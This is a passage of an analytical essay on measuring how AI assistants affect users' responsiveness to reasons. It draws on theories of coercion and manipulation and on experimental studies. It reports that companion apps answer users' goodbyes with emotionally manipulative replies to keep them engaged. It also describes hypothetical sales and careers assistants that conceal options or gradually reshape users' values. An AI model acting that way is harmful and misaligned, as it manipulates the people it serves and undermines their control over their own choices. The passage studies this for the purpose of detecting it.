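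The record contains only the reasons that came up. If nobody has offered the subscriber a two-year contract, her history doesn't show whether she would notice the problem with one. Averages over long periods also hide recent changes. Suppose a user acted on 95 of the 100 sufficient reasons she met in the first ten months of a year, and on 8 of the 20 she met in the last two. Her rate for the whole year is 86 percent, but her rate for the last two months is 40 percent. A tester would do better to compare shorter periods before and after the user began to rely on the assistant.

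### Two scores for a stated list of reasons

A simple calculation based on these theories can illustrate degrees of responsiveness, though it is not an established measure. A researcher lists n sufficient reasons to act otherwise and gives each reason i a positive weight wᵢ for its importance. She then tests each reason in a separate version of the situation. She sets rᵢ to 1 if the person recognises the reason and 0 if not. She sets cᵢ to 1 if the person also changes their choice because of it, and 0 otherwise.

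Receptivity score = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Reactivity score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Reactivity can't exceed receptivity, because nobody can act on a reason she hasn't recognised. The formulas use the list from the proportion measure and, like Coates and Swenson, separate recognising a reason from acting on it. They don't measure whether the pattern is intelligible, which a researcher would have to judge separately.

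Suppose a buyer is considering the fitness app, and the researcher lists ten facts, any one of which would be sufficient reason to decline. All the figures here are invented. Before she talks to a sales assistant, the buyer recognises nine of the ten and acts on six:

- The app does not run on her phone.
- The fee would leave her short of rent.
- The contract lasts two years.
- The company sells its users' health data.
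- The free version does everything she needs.
- She already pays for a similar app.

After the conversation she recognises eight reasons and acts on only the first two. The assistant presented the long contract as a promise to herself, and she no longer sees it as a reason to decline. She still recognises the other three reasons that used to stop her, but subscribes anyway.

With equal weights, her receptivity score falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and her reactivity score from 0.6 to 0.2. At first she acted on six of the nine reasons she recognised, or 67 percent, and afterwards on two of eight, or 25 percent. The assistant has only slightly reduced the number of reasons she recognises, but it has made her much less likely to act on them. Telling her again about the health data would probably achieve little. A day's wait before payment might help more, if the effect of the conversation wears off. If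 her receptivity had fallen sharply instead, the researcher would suspect deception or distraction, and better information would be the obvious remedy.

The fall is a loss only if the reasons are still sufficient after the conversation. If the assistant truthfully told her that her employer would pay for the new app, already paying for a similar one might no longer be a good enough reason to decline. The researcher should then drop that reason from the list for both scores. Otherwise, the calculation would penalise an assistant for giving her useful information.

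The scores also depend heavily on the weights, even when the buyer's answers stay the same. One researcher might give a weight of 5 to each of the two most immediate problems, that the app won't run and that the buyer can't afford it, and 1 to everything else. Another might give the 5s to the long contract and the sale of health data, because their effects last longest. The weights add up to 18 in both cases.

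| Weights | Receptivity before and after | Reactivity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reasons equal | 90% → 80% | 60% → 20% |
| Phone and rent count five times as much | 94% → 89% | 78% → 56% |
| Contract and health data count five times as much | 94% → 67% | 78% → 11% |

The buyer still acts on more than half of what matters according to the researcher who cares most about the phone and the rent, but she has lost almost all of her reactivity according to the one who cares most about the contract and the data. The fall in reactivity equals the share of the total weight given to the four reasons she stopped acting on, which is 4/10, 4/18 or 12/18 depending on the weights. With extreme enough weights, a researcher could produce almost any fall between 0 and 100 percentage points.

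The buyer's score cannot rise under any choice of weights, because after the conversation she acts on no reason that she had ignored before. If she had started to act on some new reasons while neglecting old ones, the weights could determine whether the assistant counted as having helped or harmed her. To make the result harder to rig, a researcher should therefore fix the weights before seeing any answers and report the result under several defensible sets. In this case, the researcher could report a loss of between 22 and 67 points under the three sets.

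If chance affects what people do, researchers also need to test a person's response to each reason more than once to calculate a score. But the person would remember the earlier conversations, so researchers would usually have to estimate scores from groups of people.

### Does one lapse show lost control?

Chandra Sripada's fallibility paradox concerns someone who performs a fairly demanding mental task over a long series of trials. She is deeply committed to doing her best, and the psychological processes behind her actions are extremely reliable, so she counts as reasons-responsive on every trial. Like any human, though, she will occasionally make an error. If she has a 99.5 percent chance of getting each trial right, she will make about five errors in 1,000 trials, and her chance of making none is below 1 percent. Sripada argues that theories of reasons-responsiveness imply that she is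 responsible for these rare errors, even though she is powerless to avoid making them.

Making responsiveness a matter of degree does not solve the paradox. The situation where she gets the trial right is very close to the one where she slips, so on Coates and Swenson's account she is highly reactive even when she errs. A proportion of 99.5 percent is excellent, and so is her record over time. Fischer and Ravizza might say that she is responsible but not blameworthy, as they said of the agoraphobic Fred. That would soften the conclusion but would not explain how she controlled the error.

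A test of AI influence can avoid that dispute about responsibility, but it must allow for ordinary error. A high score means that someone responds reliably across a list of reasons, though she may still have had no real control over a particular slip. A single slip is weak evidence that an assistant has damaged her responsiveness.

Suppose an assistant has badly affected 10 of its 1,000 users, who ignore half of the sufficient reasons they meet, while the other 990 ignore one in twenty. If every user meets one such reason, about 5 of the affected users and 50 of the others will ignore it, so someone who ignores it has only about a one in eleven chance of being affected. If every user meets three reasons and the errors are independent, someone who ignores all three has about a nine in ten chance of being affected. But errors are often not independent, because a user who is tired or in a hurry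 may ignore three good reasons in one evening even if the assistant has not affected them.

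## Does a coerced person fail the test?

A coerced person can pass a test that measures only reasons-responsiveness, even though coercion at gunpoint is one of the clearest cases of lost control. If a robber points a gun at a woman and demands her wallet, and she hands it over, she has recognised an excellent reason and acted on it. She would keep the wallet if the gun were obviously a toy, and she might plead or run if the wallet held her child's only dose of medicine. A researcher who varied the facts in this way would give her high scores for receptivity and reactivity, yet the robber decided what happened to her money.

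Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes physical coercion from volitional coercion, which usually works through a threat. Frankfurt (1988), in *Coercion and moral responsibility*, describes a physical case in which a man presses another man's wrist until he drops his knife. The victim makes no choice, so there is nothing to test. A threat, however, works only on someone who responds to reasons, since a person who ignored a robber's gun would not hand over her wallet. *Autonomy under threat* (2009) argues along similar lines that threats abuse a person's autonomy rather than violate it.

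### Worse off than what?

Most modern work on coercion goes back to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees. Both definitions need a baseline, the course of events that the proposal is compared with.

In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. Compared with what normally happens, the statistical baseline, the slave gains by agreeing, so the proposal is an offer. But nobody ought to beat him or own him, so compared with what ought to happen, the moral baseline, he loses by refusing and the proposal is a threat. Nozick uses the baseline that describes the course of events the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not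 to be beaten at all, so Nozick counts the proposal as a threat. Critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide this.

Alan Wertheimer's two-pronged theory defines coercion in moral terms. A proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and the victim is morally entitled to give in. In Kiener's illustration, a threat to trample someone's flowers doesn't entitle her to kill, but a threat to cut off her arm may entitle her to damage a car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought the right baseline for telling threats from offers depends on what is at issue. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on his work, gives the case of a man who will rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. This is an offer if the alternative is drowning, but a threat if the man has a duty to rescue the swimmer for nothing.

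Frankfurt uses a third baseline, which is what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. Another course handout, *Coercion* (2026), calls this the subtraction baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than they were last week, but he is only making a poorer offer. Withholding a benefit becomes a threat when the proposer has someone in his power. He has her in his power only if she needs the benefit badly, can't readily get it elsewhere, and faces an unfair price for it.

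These baselines would also give different results for a companion app. Suppose the app has stored two years of a man's conversations, and the company will delete them unless he starts paying $20 a month. If the company has always deleted old records from free accounts, the proposal is an offer on the statistical baseline. If he has a right to his records, it is a threat on the moral baseline. Unless the company has the man in its power, it looks like an offer on Frankfurt's baseline, because there would be no records without the company. His responsiveness score is the same whichever baseline is correct, because he pays for a good reason.

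### Can a theory of responsiveness explain the robbery?

A defender of the theory could say that a gun frightens people so badly that they stop responding to anything else, and this is sometimes true. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a man is pathologically terrified of bees, and someone threatens him with a sting unless he performs some action. He may see that the sting would be the lesser evil, but he can't stop his fear from determining what he does. A tester could detect this by demanding more, because he might give up $10, $1,000 or his house with equal speed.

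For Frankfurt, only people like this man are truly coerced. The threat must arouse a desire that the victim can't resist and would prefer not to be moved by. A robbery victim who calmly judges that her wallet isn't worth her life has made a reasonable choice and remains responsible for it. Frankfurt therefore agrees with the responsiveness test about both people, but his view doesn't support the claim that the calm victim has lost control too.

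Another reply is that coercion can excuse people without removing their control. If a bank clerk hands over the bank's money at gunpoint, she knows what she is doing, and her employer excuses her because it was the sensible thing to do. Whether a threat excuses someone depends on what they are told to do. Kiener notes that a threat to break someone's window would not excuse a killing, though the threat may still be a wrongful interference. Frankfurt's essay opens with a prisoner who confesses because the police threaten to beat him. A court may throw out the confession as coerced, while the accomplices he betrayed think he should have taken the beating.

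This reply works better for a theory of responsibility than for a test of AI influence. If an assistant threatened its users, the company could hardly defend it by saying that the users had good reasons to give in.

The remaining reply adds a second condition about who created the reasons and the options. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that most accounts since Nozick explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes. A responsiveness score takes that situation as given and measures only how well she handles it.

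*On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) discusses one way to fill the gap, which is to object that successful coercion makes a person pursue an end she sees no good independent reason to pursue. The woman has no reason of her own to enrich the robber. A tester could therefore set aside every reason the influencer created and ask whether the person still has a reason to do what she did. But ordinary jobs would fail this test too. A shop worker may have no reason to stack shelves at six in the morning except the one her employer created by paying her.

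The robber's gun makes keeping the wallet far worse than it was, whereas the employer's wage leaves the worker free to stay at home on the same terms as before. But someone making an offer can also take away alternatives. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer coerces if the proposer actively prevents the recipient from being better off, for example by offering her a badly paid job while stopping her from finding other work. An assistant that conceals the $150 air purifier and then offers 10 percent off the $400 model does something similar on a small scale.

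Frankfurt would object that the source of the pressure makes no difference to freedom. He imagines a man at a fork in the road who takes the right-hand path because someone will start an avalanche if he goes left. In a second version, the man sees that natural conditions will cause the avalanche. Frankfurt sees no reason to call him less free in one version than in the other. He may be right about the man, but a test of influence has the narrower purpose of showing what a particular influencer did to a person's control, and someone made the left-hand path dangerous only in the first version.

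### Nagging, guilt and emotional blackmail

Threats are rare in everyday influence, but milder pressure is common. In a case from Faden, Beauchamp and King, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and her colleagues class such cases as manipulation, which they place between persuasion and coercion. Kligman and Culver draw the line between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect a rational person to resist them.

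The patient would pass a responsiveness test, because a good relationship with his doctor is a real reason and he would presumably refuse a drug that might kill him. No one is hiding anything from him, either. Similarly, a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about what she wants, and her father may buy it because an evening of peace is worth the money.

Emotional blackmail is the easiest of these tactics to describe in terms of options. Someone who will sulk or withdraw his friendship unless he gets his way has attached a penalty to refusal, as the robber did, though a smaller one. Nagging also penalizes refusal, with more nagging. Guilt is harder to classify. If a man has promised to visit his mother, her reminder may make him feel guilty, but the promise gave him the reason to go. If she invents a grievance to keep him at home, she attaches a penalty to leaving and also misleads him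 about his reasons, which is a separate fault.

### Companion chatbots and the goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied this kind of pressure in apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. They first measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, and found a farewell in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across three sets of real chats. Longer chats were more likely to include one.

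They then audited six popular apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers coded each reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 37.4 percent of the 1,000 replies from five apps. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, so companion apps evidently don't need it.

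In an experiment to measure the effect on people, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, then chose and sent a goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could end the conversation with a button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies, though the neutral reply was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

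| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| There is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| The user hasn't answered yet | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

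All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The reply that promised one more thing, which the researchers call a fear-of-missing-out appeal, worked best and made people no more inclined to quit. Participants' ratings of their own feelings suggest that curiosity explained its effect, while anger explained some of the extra messages people sent in response to all five replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. Guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year, but none of the experiments tested this.

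A responsiveness test would detect a loss of control here only if people had a sufficient reason to leave and ignored it. The participants had no such reason, since the experimenters had told them to say goodbye and staying took about a minute. Many sent a courteous reply, which doesn't suggest a failure of reason. But suppose some participants had a bus to catch, and some of those missed it to hear the "one more thing". A tester could compare everyone in that group with people who had the same bus to catch but received the neutral farewell. If fewer people in the first group left on time, that would be a fall in reactivity.

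Some evidence suggests that such a fall would appear. The researchers coded 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4 percent of them the person said again that they were leaving. These people still recognised what they meant to do but were slower to do it. Receptivity may matter too. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation if they perceive a manipulative intent. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting the fear-of-missing-out appeal. Readers in the 2025 experiment rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were judging someone else's conversation, which is probably easier.

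Karpas also reports that most state chatbot safety bills in the US focus on transparency, such as regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. Michal Luria, who studies these apps at the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects that nearly all users already know this. A reminder wouldn't remove the curiosity or the pressure.

### The condition on options

A user is still responsive to reasons if she would leave to catch a bus but stays on an idle evening because leaving has started to feel cruel. To detect the pressure on her, the test also needs a condition on her options. An influence fails this condition if it changes her choice by making refusal worse for her than it would have been without the influence, or worse than she is entitled to.

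The first comparison is enough for the cases of the robber, the sulking friend and the assistant that hides the cheaper purifier. The slave's case needs the second, because he would have been beaten even if his owner had proposed nothing. The second comparison requires someone to state in advance what users are entitled to, such as closing an account or ending a conversation without a penalty. Emotional burdens count as well as financial ones, but only if they affect the choice, which a tester can check by removing the burden and seeing whether the choice changes. Like a responsiveness score, the condition doesn't require proof of intent.

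Accurate warnings pass the condition, because an assistant that reports a danger hasn't created it. Wages and discounts pass too. A police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot does not pass, and this seems right, because the officer takes away the gunman's control, though with good justification. A harder case is Joel Feinberg's millionaire, who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg calls this offer coercive even though it adds to her options. Unless the millionaire owes her the money, the offer passes, and the objection has to be that he exploits her need.

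The condition would also miss the most effective of the farewell messages, "One more thing", which promises a reward for staying without making leaving any worse. But the experimenters had fixed the line before the conversation began, so the companion had nothing in particular to tell.

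## Can a manipulated person pass the test?

Unlike a robber, who changes his victim's options but not her values, a manipulator could leave a person's options alone and change what she cares about until she does what he wants for reasons she accepts. She might still recognise reasons and act on them as well as before.

This possibility is the basis of the manipulation argument. Incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out free will and responsibility, use it against compatibilist theories of every kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out roughly as follows:

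1. A person whom someone manipulates into an action in a certain way is not free or morally responsible, even if she meets the compatibilists' conditions, such as being responsive to reasons.
2. An ordinary person in a deterministic world does not differ from her in any relevant respect.
3. Therefore, an ordinary person in a deterministic world is not free or morally responsible.

The first premise relies on imaginary cases, and a good case is hard to write. Readers have to feel sure that the person isn't responsible, but the manipulation must leave her responsiveness to reasons intact. If it damages her responsiveness, a compatibilist can say that she doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility.

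### Professor Plum

The best-known cases are Derk Pereboom's. In all four, Professor Plum murders Ms. White for selfish reasons.

In Case 1, neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain states with a radio-like device. Just before he starts to think about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have decided this without the intervention. But he is acting in character, because he often reasons selfishly, and no irresistible desire drives him. He sometimes acts on moral reasons when his selfish reasons are weak, and he would have spared White in some situations where his reasons were different. He therefore still has the responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza require.

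In Case 2, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but do not interfere with him directly. In Case 3, his home and community trained him rigorously to reason this way. In Case 4, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Plum is equally reasons-responsive in all four cases, since he weighs selfish and moral reasons and would sometimes choose differently if they changed.

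Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, lays out Pereboom's argument. Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, and no difference between one case and the next can explain why he would become responsible, so he isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case. It doesn't matter to Pereboom that some of these factors are other people, and he would still say Plum wasn't responsible if the manipulator were a machine that had come into existence by chance.

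Some readers suspect that the button gives Plum an irresistible urge after all. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom replies by supposing that the neuroscientists produce exactly 15 units of egoism, the least that will guarantee the murder. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, the murder would have required 16 units, so he would have spared White. Pereboom compares the button to a bad smell, which can make people judge others more harshly but doesn't stop them from being agents.

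The pay rise is an odd way to show responsiveness, because it may improve Plum's mood without giving him a new reason to spare White. A better check would change his reasons, for example by making it certain that the police would catch him.

A test with a baseline would also do better on Case 1 than Fischer and Ravizza's threshold. White's life is a sufficient reason not to kill her. Plum would have acted on that reason if nobody had pressed the button, but didn't after someone pressed it, so a tester who compared the two situations would find a loss of reactivity. The comparison isn't possible in Case 2, because Plum never existed without the programming.

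Buckareff objects that Plum doesn't exercise agency in Case 1. He compares the case to one from Christopher Peacocke, in which a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and produces the nerve impulses that carry them out. The man's body moves as he intends, but only because someone else decided it should. Buckareff argues that the neuroscientists likewise guarantee the outcome by intervening in Plum's brain, and that ordinary determinism involves no such second agent. However, Peacocke's scientist intervenes between the man's intention and his movement, whereas Plum still deliberates after the button is pressed. Buckareff's argument also applies only to direct manipulation, so it doesn't cover Case 2, in which Plum is programmed.

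### Beth and Ernie

Alfred Mele's Beth is hard to test even though she can be compared with her earlier self. Brainwashers secretly work on her overnight, and she wakes up with almost the same psychology as Ann, whom she did not resemble at all the day before. Suppose Ann lives for her work, while Beth used to live for her friends. If Ann acts on nine out of ten sufficient reasons, Beth now does too, but she may also have acted on nine out of ten before, when her reasons were different. Her score would then stay the same even though nearly everything she cared about had changed. Mele thinks Ann acts freely and Beth does not. Since they are now so alike, he concludes that only their histories can explain the difference.

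In Mele's zygote argument, nobody ever replaces the manipulated person's values. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, assembles the atoms of a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will perform a particular action thirty years later. In Torek's version, from *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Ernie steals a wallet. He is mentally healthy, has excellent self-control and deliberates reliably, so he is as responsive to reasons as anyone. Bernie, whose parents conceived him in the ordinary way, deliberates just as Ernie does and also steals a wallet. According to the argument, the way Diana made Ernie means he isn't responsible for the theft, and Bernie isn't responsible either because he doesn't differ from Ernie in any relevant way.

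### Accepting the result or finding a difference

Some compatibilists take the "hard line" and reject the first premise. Frankfurt held that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, she would be responsible for what she did because of it. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it doesn't matter whether they are natural forces or another person's plans. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) quotes an earlier passage in which Frankfurt set a limit. The person isn't free if the manipulator keeps interfering, but she may be free if he gives her a stable character and then leaves her to respond to the world herself.

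McKenna also defends the hard line. He sees no way to rule out that someone could artificially produce the same causes that make an ordinary determined person responsible. If so, compatibilists can't expect to find a relevant difference between the manipulated person and the ordinary one in every case.

Other compatibilists take the soft line. They agree that the manipulated person isn't responsible, but reject the second premise because they see a relevant difference between her and an ordinary determined person. Buckareff replies this way, as do Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who propose that Diana has a more stable causal influence on the theft than Ernie does. Fischer has combined the two lines. In 2006 he granted that Plum is responsible in the first three cases but denied that he is blameworthy. In the later exchange with Pereboom, he denied that Plum is responsible in Case 1, arguing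 that the mechanism there isn't Plum's own.

### When are a person's values her own?

Some properties depend on the past. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, even if it looks exactly like one. Compatibilists who add a history condition think responsibility also depends on the past, whereas Frankfurt thinks it depends only on what the person is like when she acts.

Gary Watson used the case of Robert Alton Harris, who callously murdered two boys, to show how strongly a person's history affects our judgement of them. Harris's life had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty and detention. Watson was careful not to suggest that this history had taken away Harris's capacity for responsible action, but he observed that learning about it makes people ambivalent about blaming him.

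Fischer and Ravizza's history condition requires the mechanism to be the person's own. She must have taken responsibility for it, which means she sees her choices as affecting the world and accepts that others may fairly hold her to moral expectations. She must also have come to these beliefs in an appropriate way, not through deception or brainwashing. Beth has not taken responsibility for the ways of deciding that she woke up with. One objection is that the condition excuses people who never see themselves as responsible, although we often blame people for that.

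Haji requires instead that a person act from authentic values. She must have acquired them in a way that helped her assess them and left her free not to act on them. In his example, a child who has had sweetness beaten into her is less able to develop values of her own. Haji treats authenticity as a separate condition from control, so he can say that Beth controls her actions but acts on values that aren't hers. A tester could use this separation by reporting a user's responsiveness scores alongside a record of how her values had changed.

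Mele's condition on how a person acquires her values is only negative. It rules out values that she cannot shed and that someone gave her by bypassing her ability to evaluate them. According to *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, the capacities at issue in such theories are those to critically assess, endorse and sustain one's values.

But a manipulator could arrange the required history too. The neuroscientists in Case 2 could program Plum to grow up taking responsibility for his way of deciding. Fischer and Ravizza acknowledge this possibility. Someone could also cultivate a child's ability to question her values, as Haji requires, while foreseeing exactly where her questions would lead. Ernie already meets Mele's condition, and Mele concludes that a compatibilist who wants to resist the zygote argument must accept that Ernie is responsible.

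The objection is less troubling for a test of AI influence. If a company made sure that its users heard accurate information about each new value, considered the case against it and felt free to reject it, the company would have given up most of the methods that make manipulation effective. It could still choose which true facts to present, so a tester would have to check what the assistant had left out.

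### How do people judge manipulated agents?

The first premise rests on what people find obvious, so researchers have asked people about it. Sripada gave 240 people a story about Bill, who thinks clearly, decides to kill Mrs. White and wholeheartedly endorses what he has done. Half of them read that Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination, had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and secretly scripted his upbringing so that he would want her dead. The others read that another family adopted Bill before Dr. Z could begin, and that Bill came to hate Mrs. White by chance. In the first group, 36 percent agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 91 percent in the second.

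Sripada also asked whether Bill had acted on corrupted information, such as lies about Mrs. White, and whether the killing conflicted with who he was deep down. In his statistical model, the answers to these questions accounted for 82 percent of the effect of manipulation on judgements about Bill's freedom. He then gave another 120 people the same manipulation story but added that Bill knew the truth about Mrs. White, had learned right from wrong and had core values that permitted killing her. This time, 66 percent said that Bill acted of his own free will. Sripada concluded that people object to damage to a person's psychological capacities, not to the person's lack of ultimate control over their values.

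If Sripada is right, a responsiveness test would identify many of the manipulated people whom the public considers unfree. Someone who has heard only lies about Mrs. White will fail to recognise reasons to leave her alone. He argues that any realistic Dr. Z would have to manipulate people in this way, suppressing other opinions and concealing the effects of violence.

In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson found a flaw in the questions. Two of the three statements about Bill's deep self mentioned Dr. Z, and one of them said that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to". People who agreed might have meant that Dr. Z had ultimately determined the killing, which is the incompatibilist's complaint. Björnsson removed Dr. Z from the statements and analysed responses from the 301 of 361 recruits who answered two control questions correctly. This time, 43 percent of the effect of manipulation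 remained after he accounted for corrupted information and the deep self. The data also better fitted models in which judgements about Bill's deep self did not cause the judgements about his freedom. People seem to object to manipulation for a reason that no responsiveness score would capture.

One possibility is that the manipulator bypasses the person's own thinking. Murray and Lombrozo, in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments with 480 people each. In one story, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee, the drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks a table onto a man, killing him. Participants rated each character's causation, free will, responsibility and blame on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged these ratings.

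Murray and Lombrozo changed one feature at a time and found that the second person's rating didn't depend significantly on whether the first was a human being, acted intentionally or foresaw the second person's action. Whether the first person bypassed the second's mental states mattered most. When the first person deliberately caused the second to kill someone, the killer's average rating was 5.42 if the first person did it by altering the killer's surroundings and 3.63 if by bypassing the killer's mental states.

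Murray and Lombrozo also describe a 2013 study in which Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases and found that people's ratings of freedom, responsibility and blame differed across all four. People evidently give weight to differences that Pereboom says don't matter, though they could be wrong to do so.

Another difference is that Plum is the only person in his world who has been manipulated. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* reports an experiment on this with 273 people. They read about Katie, who kills a man because of either her upbringing or the past and the laws of nature. On average, participants rated her freedom and responsibility at 4.83 out of 7 if only her behaviour was determined in this way, and at 5.67 if everyone's was. It made no significant difference whether the cause was her upbringing or the laws of nature. Observers might therefore judge a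 user to be freer if an assistant had changed a whole population's values than if it had changed only hers, although she would have no more control.

*It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* (2022) argues that very few people share the intuitions on which the zygote argument about Ernie rests.

Judgements like these can show whether a premise is as obvious as its defenders assume, and which features of a story people react to. But most people might be mistaken, so their judgements can't establish whether Bill or Ernie is responsible. The judgements are also easily swayed, as Sripada's extra paragraph showed. Still, they give a tester some reason to record whether an influence bypassed the user's thinking, because people treat this as a serious loss even when the person then acts deliberately.

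### A change that the scores miss

The manipulation argument combines two questions that a tester can treat separately. One is whether determinism removes responsibility, which the tester can leave open, as in the eBook experiment.

Beth's case suggests that someone can change a person's values without reducing her responsiveness. This is a direct problem for the test because Beth's scores don't show that her values were changed.

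A slower version could happen with an AI assistant. Suppose in January a woman has ten sufficient reasons to refuse regular Saturday shifts, and would act on nine of them. Three of the nine are that she sings in a choir on Saturdays, has lunch with her father afterwards and needs a day of rest. Over the year, her careers assistant praises every sign of ambition, stops asking about the choir and treats tiredness as a lack of focus. By December, she no longer cares about those three things, but would still act on six of the other seven reasons.

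If the researcher uses the woman's present values to decide which reasons are sufficient, he will drop the three from the list. Her reactivity score is then six out of seven, or 86 percent, compared with 90 percent in January. A drop that small could easily be chance. If he keeps the January list, her score falls to 60 percent, but he would get the same result for a woman who had thought carefully and given up her Saturdays to save for a house.

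He could also test the new values by giving Beth good reasons to doubt them. If no reason could weaken her ambition, that would be a warning sign, since Mele's condition concerns values that a person can't shed. But Beth might reconsider her devotion to work sensibly and still be judging it by other values that the brainwashers gave her.

### How close are present systems to global manipulation?

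An assistant that influences people through conversation has far less control over them than the neuroscientists in Pereboom's thought experiments have over their subject. It can't set a user's brain states directly or plan her life from birth, and she usually has friends, colleagues and memories that influence her in other directions. The assistant is more likely to change a few of her values than to replace them all.

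Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that nobody could achieve Diana's certainty either. They imagine a chain of 5,000 dominoes that should switch on a "Happy New Year" sign after 500 seconds. As the first domino falls, a solar flare leaves the sun, and its radiation disables the switch just in time to stop the sign from lighting up. No one on Earth could have known this in advance, because information can't travel faster than light. For the same reason, no manipulator inside our universe could be certain what a man will do in thirty years, even if determinism is true.

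A company doesn't need to be certain how each user will respond, though. If its assistant raised the share of users who accept weekend work from 10 to 15 percent, 50,000 more people out of a million would accept it. Experiments are needed to find out whether assistants gradually shift opinions or values on this scale.

### What would a history condition require?

To apply a history condition, a researcher would need to know what the user valued before she began to rely on the assistant. He could ask her to rank what mattered to her and record how she chose when those things conflicted. He would have to do this before she started using the assistant, because a year later she may remember something, such as singing in a choir, as less important to her than it was.

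He would also need the full conversations, since each message may look harmless on its own. The change may have come from what the assistant repeatedly praised or stopped mentioning. With a full record, he could check whether the assistant gave her false information, whether she heard the case against working every Saturday and whether she ever had a real chance to reject the advice. Comparing her with similar people who didn't use the assistant would show how much of the change might have happened anyway. The record would be extremely private, and someone with bad intentions could use it to manipulate her.

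One check is to show her the record at the end and ask whether she still endorses her new values. Dismay would be stronger evidence against the influence than contentment would be for it, because Beth would probably be content too.

Her earlier values should not automatically count as authentic, either. In *Manipulation, oppression, and the deep self*, Vargas (2018) finds that people whose preferences have adapted to oppression are especially challenging for theories that tie responsibility to a person's deep self. If the woman had avoided ambition because her family taught her that a career was not for women, an assistant that encouraged her might have helped her think for herself. The researcher would therefore need to ask how she came to hold her January values before treating their loss as damage.

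## Which reasons count, and who decides?

The woman with the careers assistant scored 86 percent by her December values and 60 percent by her January ones. Each list of reasons described her accurately at the time. Before scoring anyone, a tester has to decide what makes something a reason for that person, and philosophers disagree about this.

### One buyer, three lists of reasons

Suppose Martin is thinking of buying a sailing boat, and a tester wants to list the facts that ought to stop him. She could use his current reasons, whatever counts against the purchase given what he now believes and cares about. She could instead use the reasons he would accept after informed reflection. Bernard Williams held a view of this kind. As Graff summarises it, people have reason to do whatever they would want to do if they formed the desire by deliberating rationally. Or she could use objective reasons,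 which apply to Martin whether or not he would ever accept them. Parfit thought some reasons are like this.

The tester imagines four versions of the purchase, each with one thing against it.

| Against buying the boat | Current reason? | Reason after reflection? | Objective reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mooring fees would leave him short of rent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| His horoscope warns against large purchases | Yes | No | No |
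| The hull is rotten, according to a survey he hasn't read | No | Yes | Yes |
| He would be poor at 75, which doesn't bother him and never would, however carefully he thought about it | No | No | Yes |

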